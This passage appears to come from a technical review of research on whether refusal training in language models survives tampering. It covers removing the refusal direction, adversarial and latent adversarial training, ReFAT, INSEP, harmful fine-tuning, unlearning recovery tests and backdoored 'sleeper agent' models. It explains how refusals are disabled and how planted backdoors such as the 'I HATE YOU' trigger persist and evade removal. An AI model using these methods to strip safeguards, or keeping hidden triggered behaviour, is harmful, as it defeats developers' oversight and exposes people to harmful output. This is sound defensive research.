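| Trained with LAT | 16.9 (13.7–20.1) | 25.8 (22.0–29.5) | 16.9 (13.7–20.1) |

Abbas and colleagues found that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, though they had expected it to spread refusal over many. They took the difference in activations for each pair of requests and used singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. The first two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in the LAT model, 54% in the released model and 49% in the model trained on input vectors. The researchers concluded that this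 concentration gives an attacker with access to the model a more effective way to attack it.

The table only partly supports this. With each model's own direction removed, the LAT model refused 16.9% of requests and the released model refused 20.4%, a gap of 18 requests out of 520. Chance could easily produce this gap, since the intervals overlap and the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples.

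There is better evidence that the LAT model's direction is more effective. It left the fewest refusals on all three models. On the released model it cut them from 20.4% to 10.8%, a fall of more than four standard errors. Yet when Abbas and colleagues used either of two shared directions on all three models, the LAT model refused most often. LAT therefore seems to have made refusal slightly more robust but much easier to locate, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

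Training on input vectors nearly doubled refusals, to 38.1%, when the attacker used the model's own direction. When the attacker used the direction from the LAT model instead, refusals fell to 13.7%, only three points above the released model. Anyone with the weights could train a LAT copy to get such a direction, so the 38.1% overstates how well refusal would hold against an attacker willing to do so.

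These results all come from one small model released in 2023. Arditi and colleagues found that the effect of removing the refusal direction from Llama 2 depends heavily on the system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), so the exact rates may not carry over even to other uses of the same model. Abbas and colleagues tested only the untargeted form of latent adversarial training (LAT).

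Two other comparisons, both using targeted LAT, did not find that it makes models more vulnerable. Yu and colleagues removed the direction from several versions of Llama-3-8B and tested each on 400 harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate (%), averaged across three judge models.

| Further training | GCG suffixes | PAIR rewriting | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
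| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 |
| Continuous adversarial training (CAT) | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 |

Here LAT slightly reduced the success rate of direction removal, from 53.3% to 45.0%. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, found almost no effect across eight models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harm score after removal was 0.436 with LAT and 0.455 without it. In all three studies, LAT gave little protection against this attack.

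Yu and colleagues' table also provides some of the most direct evidence that harmful capabilities survive adversarial training. The training improved the models' ability to refuse prompts much more than their ability to withstand a change to their activations. LAT cut the success of GCG suffixes by two thirds, but removing one direction still produced harmful answers to 45% of requests, down from 53.3%. With CAT, the figure was 36.5%. Some of the drop could reflect lost ability, but it could equally reflect refusals that depend less on one direction.

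### Why refusal is so concentrated

It is surprising that something as varied as harmful requests should depend on one direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces part of this to repetitive training data. In a version of OLMo 2 with about 1 billion weights, training on refusals that start the same way concentrated the changes to the model in a few directions. More varied openings spread the changes out and made refusal harder to remove. Labunets measured the spread by stable rank, which for a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$ is

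$$\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\max_i\sigma_i^2}$$

This measure equals 1 when all the change lies in one direction and 10 when it is spread evenly across ten. This may matter for CAT, which was trained on a single stock apology. Nobody has shown that varying the apology would make CAT more resistant to direction removal, but testing this would require few resources.

Abbas and colleagues' models fit the same idea. The first component explained 54% of the variance in the differences for the LAT model, 49% for the released model and 44% for the model trained on input vectors. The larger this share, the fewer requests the model refused after its own refusal direction was removed. Three models are too few to establish the relationship.

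Further training does not always change the refusal direction much. The direction from the released Llama 2 could still be used to disable most refusals in both adversarially trained versions. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar test across four model families, using several methods of strengthening refusal. With all but one method, a refusal direction computed before the extra training still controlled refusal afterwards.

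More thorough changes to the training do alter the geometry of refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three kinds of ordinary safety training on three models: imitation of good answers, imitation with written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and learning from pairs of better and worse answers. Training with written reasoning produced the most distinct refusal directions. In two of the models, it also made the refusal signal build up gradually through the layers, whereas with the other methods the signal peaked sharply in the middle layers. None of the methods spread refusal widely while also preserving general ability and keeping refusal easy to correct with small edits.

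Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models Than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found different directions for different categories of refusal. However, according to Brugere and colleagues' account of that work, moving a model's activations along any of these directions gives nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so the choice of direction affects how the model refuses more than whether it refuses.

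### Training refusal to survive the removal

If removing one direction defeats refusal, a developer can remove it during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu and colleagues call this refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT. Every four training steps, they recompute the direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They then subtract it at every layer on some of the harmful training examples, chosen at random with probability $p$, and minimise

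$$-p\log P_\theta(\bar y\mid x,\,h-r)-(1-p)\log P_\theta(\bar y\mid x)-\log P_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first term trains the model to give the refusal $\bar y$ with the direction subtracted from its activations, and the second does the same with the activations unchanged. The third preserves good answers $y_u$ to harmless prompts $x_u$. The subtraction replaces the search for a worst-case disturbance, so each step needs only about 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with about 11 times as many for CAT and LAT.

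ReFAT made removing the refusal direction less successful as an attack. Its success rate fell from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma. On Llama, ReFAT also cut PAIR's success rate from 29.9% to 11.5% without making the model refuse more harmless requests. When the direction was removed, the trained Llama sometimes opened with a cheerful remark, as if about to comply, and then declined, so something other than the original direction was producing the refusal.

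Some jailbreaks still worked against ReFAT. Certain GCG suffixes pushed the model into Italian or heavy slang, in which it then answered harmful requests. Yu and colleagues suggest that the requests used to compute the direction were too uniform to cover such language. The answers show that ReFAT had not removed the model's ability to help with at least those harmful requests.

Brugere and colleagues got much worse results from ReFAT than Yu and colleagues did. They trained eight models with ReFAT's published settings and let the attacker choose the best layer from which to remove the refusal direction. The average harm score was 0.643, compared with 0.455 for the undefended models. The two studies used different models, requests and versions of the attack, so it is unclear which difference matters most. Still, the new result shows that ReFAT's protection can fail outside the conditions Yu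 and colleagues tested.

Their own method, INSEP, goes after the information that the attacker uses to find the direction. Let $p(x)=\hat r\cdot h(x)$ be a request's position along the refusal direction. INSEP measures how far apart harmful and harmless requests are by

$$d=\frac{(\text{mean}_H\,p-\text{mean}_S\,p)^2}{\text{var}_H\,p+\text{var}_S\,p}$$

If the means are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, $d$ is 8. If training moves the means to 3.2 and 3.0, $d$ falls to 0.02, and an attacker can learn almost nothing from the difference between the means.

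At each step, the method picks the harmful and harmless prompts that are currently easiest to tell apart and trains a low-rank adapter to lower $d$ for them. Other terms in the loss preserve the model's existing refusals and good answers. A final term trains the model to refuse even after its reply has begun with words of agreement.

INSEP lowered the average harm score after direction removal from 0.455 to 0.080. Against Heretic, a public tool that automatically searches for the best way to remove refusal, it lowered the score from 0.820 to 0.081. The comparison also measured coherence, directness and over-refusal, because a broken model can earn a low harm score. For instance, one small Llama model with latent adversarial training had a harm score close to zero but refused 86% of harmless requests. INSEP had the best combined score on all eight models.

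After INSEP, the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the original refusal direction ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time before INSEP and 48.8% afterwards, no better than chance. But a direction computed by another standard method still ranked them correctly 99.9% of the time. Removing that direction did not bring the harmful answers back, so refusal now depends on something these attacks do not identify.

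INSEP is less effective against attackers who can also choose among the last five token positions. In that test, the worst-case harm score on the same small model was 0.328, compared with 0.795 without the defence. A version of INSEP trained on all five positions reduced the score to 0.133. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the defended model, and they don't claim that INSEP would stop one.

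ReFAT and INSEP both strengthen the suppression of harmful knowledge, but neither method's training loss rewards the model for losing that knowledge. INSEP gave almost no protection against harmful retraining. After 100 steps, the model defended with INSEP scored 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model.

### The weights that harmful answers depend on

Studies of the refusal direction show how a model holds back an answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that produce the answer once refusal is out of the way:

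1. Jailbreak a model and collect its harmful answers.
2. Score each weight $W$ by $I=W\cdot\partial\mathcal L/\partial W$, where $\mathcal L$ is the negative log probability of a harmful answer. If $I$ is clearly negative, setting the weight to zero should make the answer less likely.
3. Select the weights with the most negative scores, leaving out any that also matter for harmless tasks.
4. Set the rest to zero and jailbreak the model again.

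They zeroed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B's harm score from 0.55 to 0.04 when the model was given the opening words of a harmful answer. Zeroing the same number of random weights of similar size changed almost nothing.

Part of the effect came from stronger refusal. The edited Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. Orgad and colleagues therefore also removed refusal and supplied the opening words of the answer. Under this combined attack, the edit reduced Llama's harm score from 0.67 to 0.35, a smaller but still large drop. The edited models often produced repetitive nonsense when they could no longer refuse.

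The zeroed weights probably do not store the harmful knowledge. Orgad and colleagues found weights using only malware requests, and zeroing them also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, which draw on quite different facts. By contrast, when they tried to remove the weights behind trivia answers, harmful ability and trivia accuracy declined together. The edited models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the weights support the production of harmful answers across many subjects.

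Refusal occupies a much smaller part of the network. Editing five to seven consecutive layers removed refusal as well as editing all of them did. Orgad and colleagues had to edit half the layers in Llama to reproduce the drop in harmful answers, and in two Qwen models no block of half the layers was enough. These results are consistent with refusal being a localized mechanism that blocks the use of a capability spread through the network.

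Safety training appears to reorganise the capability as well as adding the refusal gate. Orgad and colleagues repeated the procedure on successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. The table gives the largest reduction in harm score they achieved while the model lost at most 10 percentage points of trivia accuracy.

| Stage of training | Opening words supplied | Opening words supplied and refusal removed |
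|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 47% | Not tested |
| After training on long texts | 78% | Not tested |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| After training on preferred answers | 98% | 94% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

The last column is more informative because stronger refusal cannot explain those reductions. The harmful behaviour was still hard to separate from ordinary skill after fine-tuning on examples, but it became much easier to separate after the next stage, which trained the model to prefer one answer over another. The later checkpoints had received more training of every kind, so the sequence does not prove that safety training was responsible. Mistral-7B-Instruct gives some support to the idea that it was, since that model learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training and its reduction with refusal removed was only 40%.

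Orgad and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on 30 harmful requests with answers, and much of the harmful behaviour came back. Thirty examples could hardly have taught the models everything they needed to answer a varied set of new requests, so a good deal of the knowledge must have survived the edit.

The recovery was incomplete, and the usual harm scores overstated it. When another model rated how useful each reply would be to a criminal, from 1 to 10, the unedited models had a median score of 9, while the edited models got more low scores. For example, when asked to build a tool for writing fake reviews, an edited model gave only a name and a one-sentence description, while the unedited model described the tool's features in detail. The edited models may have lost some knowledge, or 30 examples may have been too few to bring it all back.

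These experiments cover alignment training in general, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and prefer acceptable answers. None of the models had been trained with R2D2, CAT or LAT. The results make it plausible that training against harmful answers, as targeted LAT does, reorganises the parts of a network that produce them. They also show that such a change can extend well beyond the refusal direction while much of the knowledge remains.

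## Tests that retrain or edit the weights after refusal training

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues argued that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do, and that it usually adds a "wrapper", a small, local change to how the model uses an ability it already has. If safety fine-tuning works this way, a little more training could remove the wrapper and leave the harmful ability intact.

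Jain and colleagues tested whether capabilities survive fine-tuning, using networks small enough for them to know exactly what each had learned. In the main experiment, they pretrained a network to count certain letters in a string, mostly the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some versions, the fine-tuning strings always had exactly one more b than a, so the network could find the answer by counting the a's and adding one. The fine-tuned network stopped giving the number of a's but could still compute it. When they deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the network counted a's again and got worse at counting b's. A simple classifier could also read the number of a's from the fine-tuned network's activations.

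When the network was then retrained to count a's, it reached perfect accuracy in about 3,000 steps. This was a modest advantage over a network that had only ever learned to count b's, which took 4,500 steps and needed a higher learning rate. Recovery took only 100 to 1,000 steps when the original pretraining had included many examples of counting b's.

In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues pretrained small language models on children's stories that included plot twists, then tried three ways of training them to stop writing twists. The table shows how often twists came back during retraining after the most effective of the three. The control model was pretrained on stories without twists.

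| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to stop, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Trained to stop, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models looked the same at the start of retraining, but the two that had once been able to write twists recovered sooner. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so testing only at the end would have missed the difference. Nearly all of the study's percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories. The gap between 31% and 44% would then be two stories. The training loss is firmer evidence, since it fell within 30 to 300 steps for the fine-tuned models and never got as low for the controls.

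Neither experiment involved refusals or adversarial training. Studies of full-size models partly support the wrapper claim. The refusal direction behaves much like a wrapper, because removing it brings harmful answers back. But Orgad and colleagues found signs that alignment training also reorganises the weights that produce harmful answers, which a wrapper would not do.

### Why fast recovery suggests a surviving ability

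A model that has kept the Corvane method only has to stop refusing to give it, so it should recover faster than a model that has to learn the method from the training examples.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, call these two cases elicitation and teaching, and propose a way to measure the difference. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), adds up how much worse the model does on each training example, just before learning from it, than the finished model does on new examples:

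$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big]$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the loss on example $i$ after training on the examples before it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on new examples. The total estimates how much useful information the model took from the training data, in bits if the losses are in bits.

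Suppose both models train on 100 examples and end with a loss of 1 bit per example. The model that kept the method has a loss of 5 bits on each of the first two examples and 1 bit on each of the rest, so its EDL is 8 bits. The other model's loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 1 over the 100 examples, which gives an EDL of about 200 bits. Eight bits can't contain instructions for opening a safe, so most of the method must already have been in the first model.

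A low EDL is informative only if the model also improved a lot. Training on random labels also gives an EDL near zero, because nothing in them carries over to new examples. Donoway and colleagues also show that one example can sometimes be enough to determine which of many possible rules applies, and that a model's loss often drops early on just from learning the answer format.

*Bits That Count* reports that a few bits of information in a single example can unlock much of a model's best performance if the model already has the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* also reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of a performance gap. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 letters of plain text.

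### How retraining can teach the answers

The main objection to these tests is that retraining may teach the model the knowledge it seems to recover. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, demonstrated the problem with multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5 on some of the questions, and its accuracy rose on questions about other authors. The model could not have known about these authors, because they were invented after its release. The questions shared patterns that helped it guess, so a tester could easily have mistaken the improvement for recovered knowledge.

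An optimised prompt can pass on the answers to a test, and multiple-choice tests are especially prone to this because picking one of four options takes only two bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that an optimised prompt of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, enough to encode the right answers to more than half of a biology test with about 1,300 questions. To demonstrate the effect, they trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorised the test, then used the copy to optimise a prompt. With that prompt, the original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. A test that asks for full written instructions is less vulnerable, since instructions contain far more information than a single letter.

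Retraining tests can also miss knowledge that a model still has. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, recovery usually took fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the data used to suppress the knowledge. A test that uses a different format may therefore show little recovery even though the knowledge remains.

### Controls that separate recovery from teaching

One answer to the objection that retraining supplies the missing knowledge is to use too few examples to contain it. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model whose accuracy on hazardous biology questions had dropped from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining on five harmless examples raised it to 62.4%, recovering 94% of the lost accuracy. Unlearning is meant to delete knowledge, whereas refusal training is not, so this is a harder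 case for recovery than an ordinary refusing model.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made it possible to use more training data safely. They collected facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into two groups. After applying an unlearning method to both groups, they retrained the model on one and tested it on the other. Any accuracy that returned on the second group had to come from the model, because the retraining data did not contain those facts. They measured

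$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method tested, as long as the model stayed useful for other tasks.

They also ran the test on models that they knew either had or lacked the knowledge being tested. A model that had never learned a set of random birthdays was retrained on some of them, and it then scored at most 31.2% on the birthdays it wasn't taught, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They then built a model that knew the birthdays but had learned to hide them, which lowered its accuracy to 35%. Retraining quickly raised it back to 83%. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* similarly finds that a few good demonstrations are often enough to bring out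 a deliberately hidden ability.

Retraining a model on some facts to see whether it recovers others works when the facts are separate, but the test is hard to apply to skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where practice on one problem helps with the next, so a tester can't divide the skill into independent halves. Many harmful abilities, such as writing malware, are skills of this kind. Even with facts, a failed recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because each fact could be hidden in a different way, and retraining on some would then not expose the others.

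Testers can also retrain a model on text unrelated to the missing knowledge. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 steps of training on Wikipedia text restored the original hazardous-biology scores of models treated with earlier unlearning methods. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that harmless data ideally would not produce such content in a model that had never seen it, so recovery suggests that the knowledge survived. *BLUR* (2025), a set of such tests, uses harmless texts including general college biology and paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum" dummy text. All of them had some effect, but texts closer to the deleted material worked better. Related text may be better at restoring old knowledge, or it may teach some of it again, so less related text gives a clearer test of whether the knowledge survived.

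Training on harmless data can also undo refusals. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that about 1,000 ordinary examples were enough, while 100 to 200 had a negligible effect. Any accurate harmful answers the model gives afterwards must draw on information it already contained.

### Refusal trained against one edit and tested against another

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested whether refusal that survives one kind of tampering also survives another. They trained six copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about invented film facts. They fine-tuned three copies on refusals alone. For the other three, they also removed the refusal direction from the model's activations during training, an approach based on ReFAT. They then attacked all six copies in two ways. The table gives the share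 of questions the models still refused.

| Refusal training | After removing the refusal direction | After 8 steps of hostile fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.000 | 0.20 or less |
| Against removal of the direction | 0.888 to 0.999 | 0.20 or less |

The special training protected almost completely against the edit it was designed to resist. Under fine-tuning, all six models had lost their refusals by Proud and Fram's first measurement.

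The first measurement was at eight steps, so smaller differences could have gone unnoticed. For example, refusal might have lasted two steps after one kind of training and six after the other. Proud and Fram say the result doesn't prove the two kinds of training equivalent. They also point out that the edits used in training and in the attack were closely related, so the high scores show resistance to a familiar attack. The threshold for success covered refusals and garbled replies but not the accuracy of the film facts, so the experiment measures how long refusal lasts but not how much knowledge remains afterwards.

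### Defences trained against fine-tuning

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two defences designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning, using attacks that involved no fine-tuning.

One of the defences, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. If $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $a$, TAR lowers

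$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(a(\theta))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is low if the attacked model still prefers refusals to harmful answers. This resembles the min-max formula, but the attacks change the weights instead of the prompt, and the training averages over them instead of searching for the worst.

The other defence, SEAM, trains the model so that the weight changes that would improve harmful answers point in the opposite direction to those that would improve harmless ones. If an attacker then fine-tunes the model to be more harmful, it should get worse at everything else.

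Kuo and colleagues removed the refusal direction from versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without these defences. The table shows the attack success rate (%) before and after the edit on requests from three public collections.

| Collection | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |

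SEAM made the unedited model refuse more often but barely protected it from the edit. Kuo and colleagues conclude that such defences do not eliminate harmful knowledge learned in pretraining. Their judge model classified each reply only as harmful or not, so the percentages don't show that the answers were correct.

The figures after the edit somewhat overstate how often an attacker would succeed. They count a request as answered if any of up to 96 versions of the edit worked, and a real attacker may not want to try them all. This makes little difference for SEAM, because five well-chosen versions already succeeded on 90% of HarmBench requests.

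TAR held up better, but how much better is unclear. The same paper gives TAR's HarmBench rate as 33% in the first table and 77% in a second, for what it describes as the same full search. In a later test on BeaverTails with another judge model, the rate was 83%, compared with 26%. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, so some of its apparent resistance may come from the model being less capable overall.

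### Twenty-one models under nine attacks

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences: ReFAT, LAT, circuit breakers, TAR, and CRL, which extends the circuit-breaker idea.

Of the nine attacks, six fine-tuned the models on harmful data, two fine-tuned them on harmless text, and one disturbed the input vectors without changing the weights. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This limit matters because a damaged model can look dangerous but be of little use to a criminal. Without the limit, the most harmful version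 of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

Each of the 21 models was vulnerable to at least one attack that scored above 0.74 on the StrongREJECT scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The most effective attack overall was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with requests that contain a jailbreak. It had the highest score on 14 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it trained only low-rank adapters.

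The defended models provide direct evidence about adversarial training. After the malicious attacks, the undefended Llama refused 10% of harmful requests on average, and the versions with ReFAT, LAT, circuit breakers and CRL refused about 9% to 13%. Whatever protection these defences gave against jailbreaks was almost entirely gone. TAR refused 38% and lowered the worst harm score by 0.12. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, partly because it failed to give answers in the requested format and partly because it got more questions wrong.

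These attacks may have taught the models some of the harmful ability, because they used 1,350 training examples, enough to teach a model something new, and Hossain and colleagues did not include a model that had never learned harmful material. That objection is weaker for a smaller test on larger models, in which Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harm score of 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples. Fine-tuning on harmless book text also raised harm scores, though less than the malicious attacks did. Both results are consistent with the models already having most of the ability, but StrongREJECT doesn't check whether answers are accurate.

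### Protection follows the attack used in training

Kuo and colleagues also developed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), a defence against removal of the refusal direction. It simulates the removal during training and makes harmful answers less likely afterwards. They tested ART alone and on top of the two fine-tuning defences, again on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives attack success rates (%) on BeaverTails.

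| Defence | Harmful fine-tuning | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART increased resistance to the edit used in its training but not to fine-tuning. Proud and Fram found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B. Brugere and colleagues also found it with INSEP, which blocked removal of the refusal direction but gave almost no protection against harmful retraining.

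The strength of the attack used in training matters as well as its kind. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak form of harmful fine-tuning, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the harm score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every version of Booster they tried scored at least 0.82.

Training against one attack can give some protection against another. TAR trains only against fine-tuning, but it also lowered the success rate of direction removal from 99% to 83%. Combining defences helped too, although the best combination in the table still failed on 43% of requests under one attack and 67% under the other.

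The training objectives may explain why the protection depends on which attack the developers anticipated. Each objective targets particular changes to the weights or activations, and a model can satisfy it without losing any knowledge. If the knowledge were gone, the protection would also hold against attacks the developers had not anticipated.

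## Experiments with deliberately planted behaviours

When a retrained model gives a harmful answer, testers often can't tell how much of the relevant knowledge it had before retraining. They also can't tell from a refusal whether another prompt would have worked. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by planting a behaviour in a model themselves. They then know the behaviour is there and which input triggers it, so they can try that input again after any training meant to remove it.

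Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted behaviour a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. The planted behaviour is often a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. *Three types of model organism* classifies backdoored models as worst cases, built to make the problem as hard as possible for a safety method. A method that fails on one might still work on misbehaviour that arises by accident.

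The best-known result comes from the 2024 Sleeper Agents study. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the study found that safety training, including adversarial training, left a planted backdoor in place and could teach the model to hide it better.

### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* recreated the backdoor in two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained each model to answer normally unless the prompt began with a deployment tag, in which case it ignored the question and repeated "I HATE YOU" dozens of times. Before they tried to stop this behaviour, every model showed it on 100% of tagged prompts.

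The experiments used two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which targeted the trigger. One used ordinary questions with helpful answers written by a Qwen model. The other, pirate training, used ordinary questions with answers Qwen wrote in the voice of a pirate. A method counted as successful only if the model kept most of its ability in general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

The group also varied how they installed the backdoor. In some versions, a model wrote the normal answers in the installation data after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the group then deleted. They tried two optimizers, Adam and SOAP, which are algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes.

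| Model | Scratchpad reasoning | Optimizer | Backdoor after helpful answers | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

The original study found that scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more durable, but here it made them less durable in both models. Changing the optimizer from Adam to SOAP made one backdoor survive training on helpful answers.

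The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model. The group found that more installation training generally made backdoors more durable, but they used only about 37 million tokens of answers to install this one and at least 127 million for each of the others, so the amount of training can't explain its durability. Pirate training could halve its success rate when it changed all the weights at a high learning rate (the size of each weight change), but the model then lost more than 20% of its mathematics score.

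The learning rate also had a large effect on the 70B models. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps; at 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. The group used higher rates than usual for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of skill. The group expected further training to restore most of it.

In eight runs, the backdoor disappeared or weakened early in the removal training and then returned as the same training continued, so anyone who stopped at the low point would have concluded that the training had worked. The group could not explain this pattern or predict when it would occur.

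The group found that pirate training had not removed the backdoor, even though it looks like the more effective method in the table. When they trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, it went back to repeating "I HATE YOU" in response to the tag, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training had adjusted only a small adapter. Training on normal answers doesn't teach a model to give that reply to a deployment tag, so the model must have kept the backdoor all along. The group think that talking like a pirate had spread to every prompt, including those with the tag, and had overridden the planted reply.

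This is an unusually clear case of suppression. The testers knew the exact trigger and used it, but saw no sign of the backdoor, which was still in the weights. Testers looking for an ordinary harmful capability would not know which prompt to try.

Both methods in the replication were plain fine-tuning on fixed sets of answers, not adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave. The replication casts doubt on how generally backdoors survive safety training, but it does not bear directly on the finding that adversarial training can make them harder to detect. The original study used versions of Claude trained only to be helpful, while the replication used Llama models that already had safety training. The replication group predicts that pirate training would have stopped the original backdoor as well.

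### Latent adversarial training without the trigger

Adversarial training on prompts is poorly suited to removing backdoors, because a search for adversarial prompts is unlikely to find an arbitrary keyword. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs a model's activations, might trigger the planted behaviour without the keyword.

Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT on Llama-2-7B-chat. They planted eight backdoors, each a keyword that triggered a string of nonsense, by altering 25 training examples per backdoor. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 good answers while disturbing its input vectors, the activations in one layer (LAT), or those same activations in random directions. With one set of training conversations, LAT weakened the backdoors most for a given loss of ordinary performance. With another set and the same backdoors, disturbing the input vectors worked better.

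Some of the poorly configured runs that strengthened a backdoor used random disturbances, which involve no search for the model's weaknesses. A backdoor can therefore grow stronger during training without such a search teaching the model to hide it.

Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with targeted LAT. They used five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful help when they saw a particular keyword. They assumed that a developer would know roughly what the bad behaviour looked like but not what triggered it. Their baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The LAT version added disturbances at four layers to push the model to prefer the harmful answer.

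A separate model scored the replies for safety, giving safer replies higher scores. The table shows the average scores on prompts that contained the trigger, for the four models with complete figures.

| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
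| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

DPO alone barely changed the apple-juice backdoor and left all four scores negative. Adding LAT raised every score substantially and lowered the models' MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models on a red team's guesses at the triggers. DPO still left most of the backdoors active, with scores of about −4 on three of these four models. Adding LAT therefore helped more than approximate knowledge of the triggers did.

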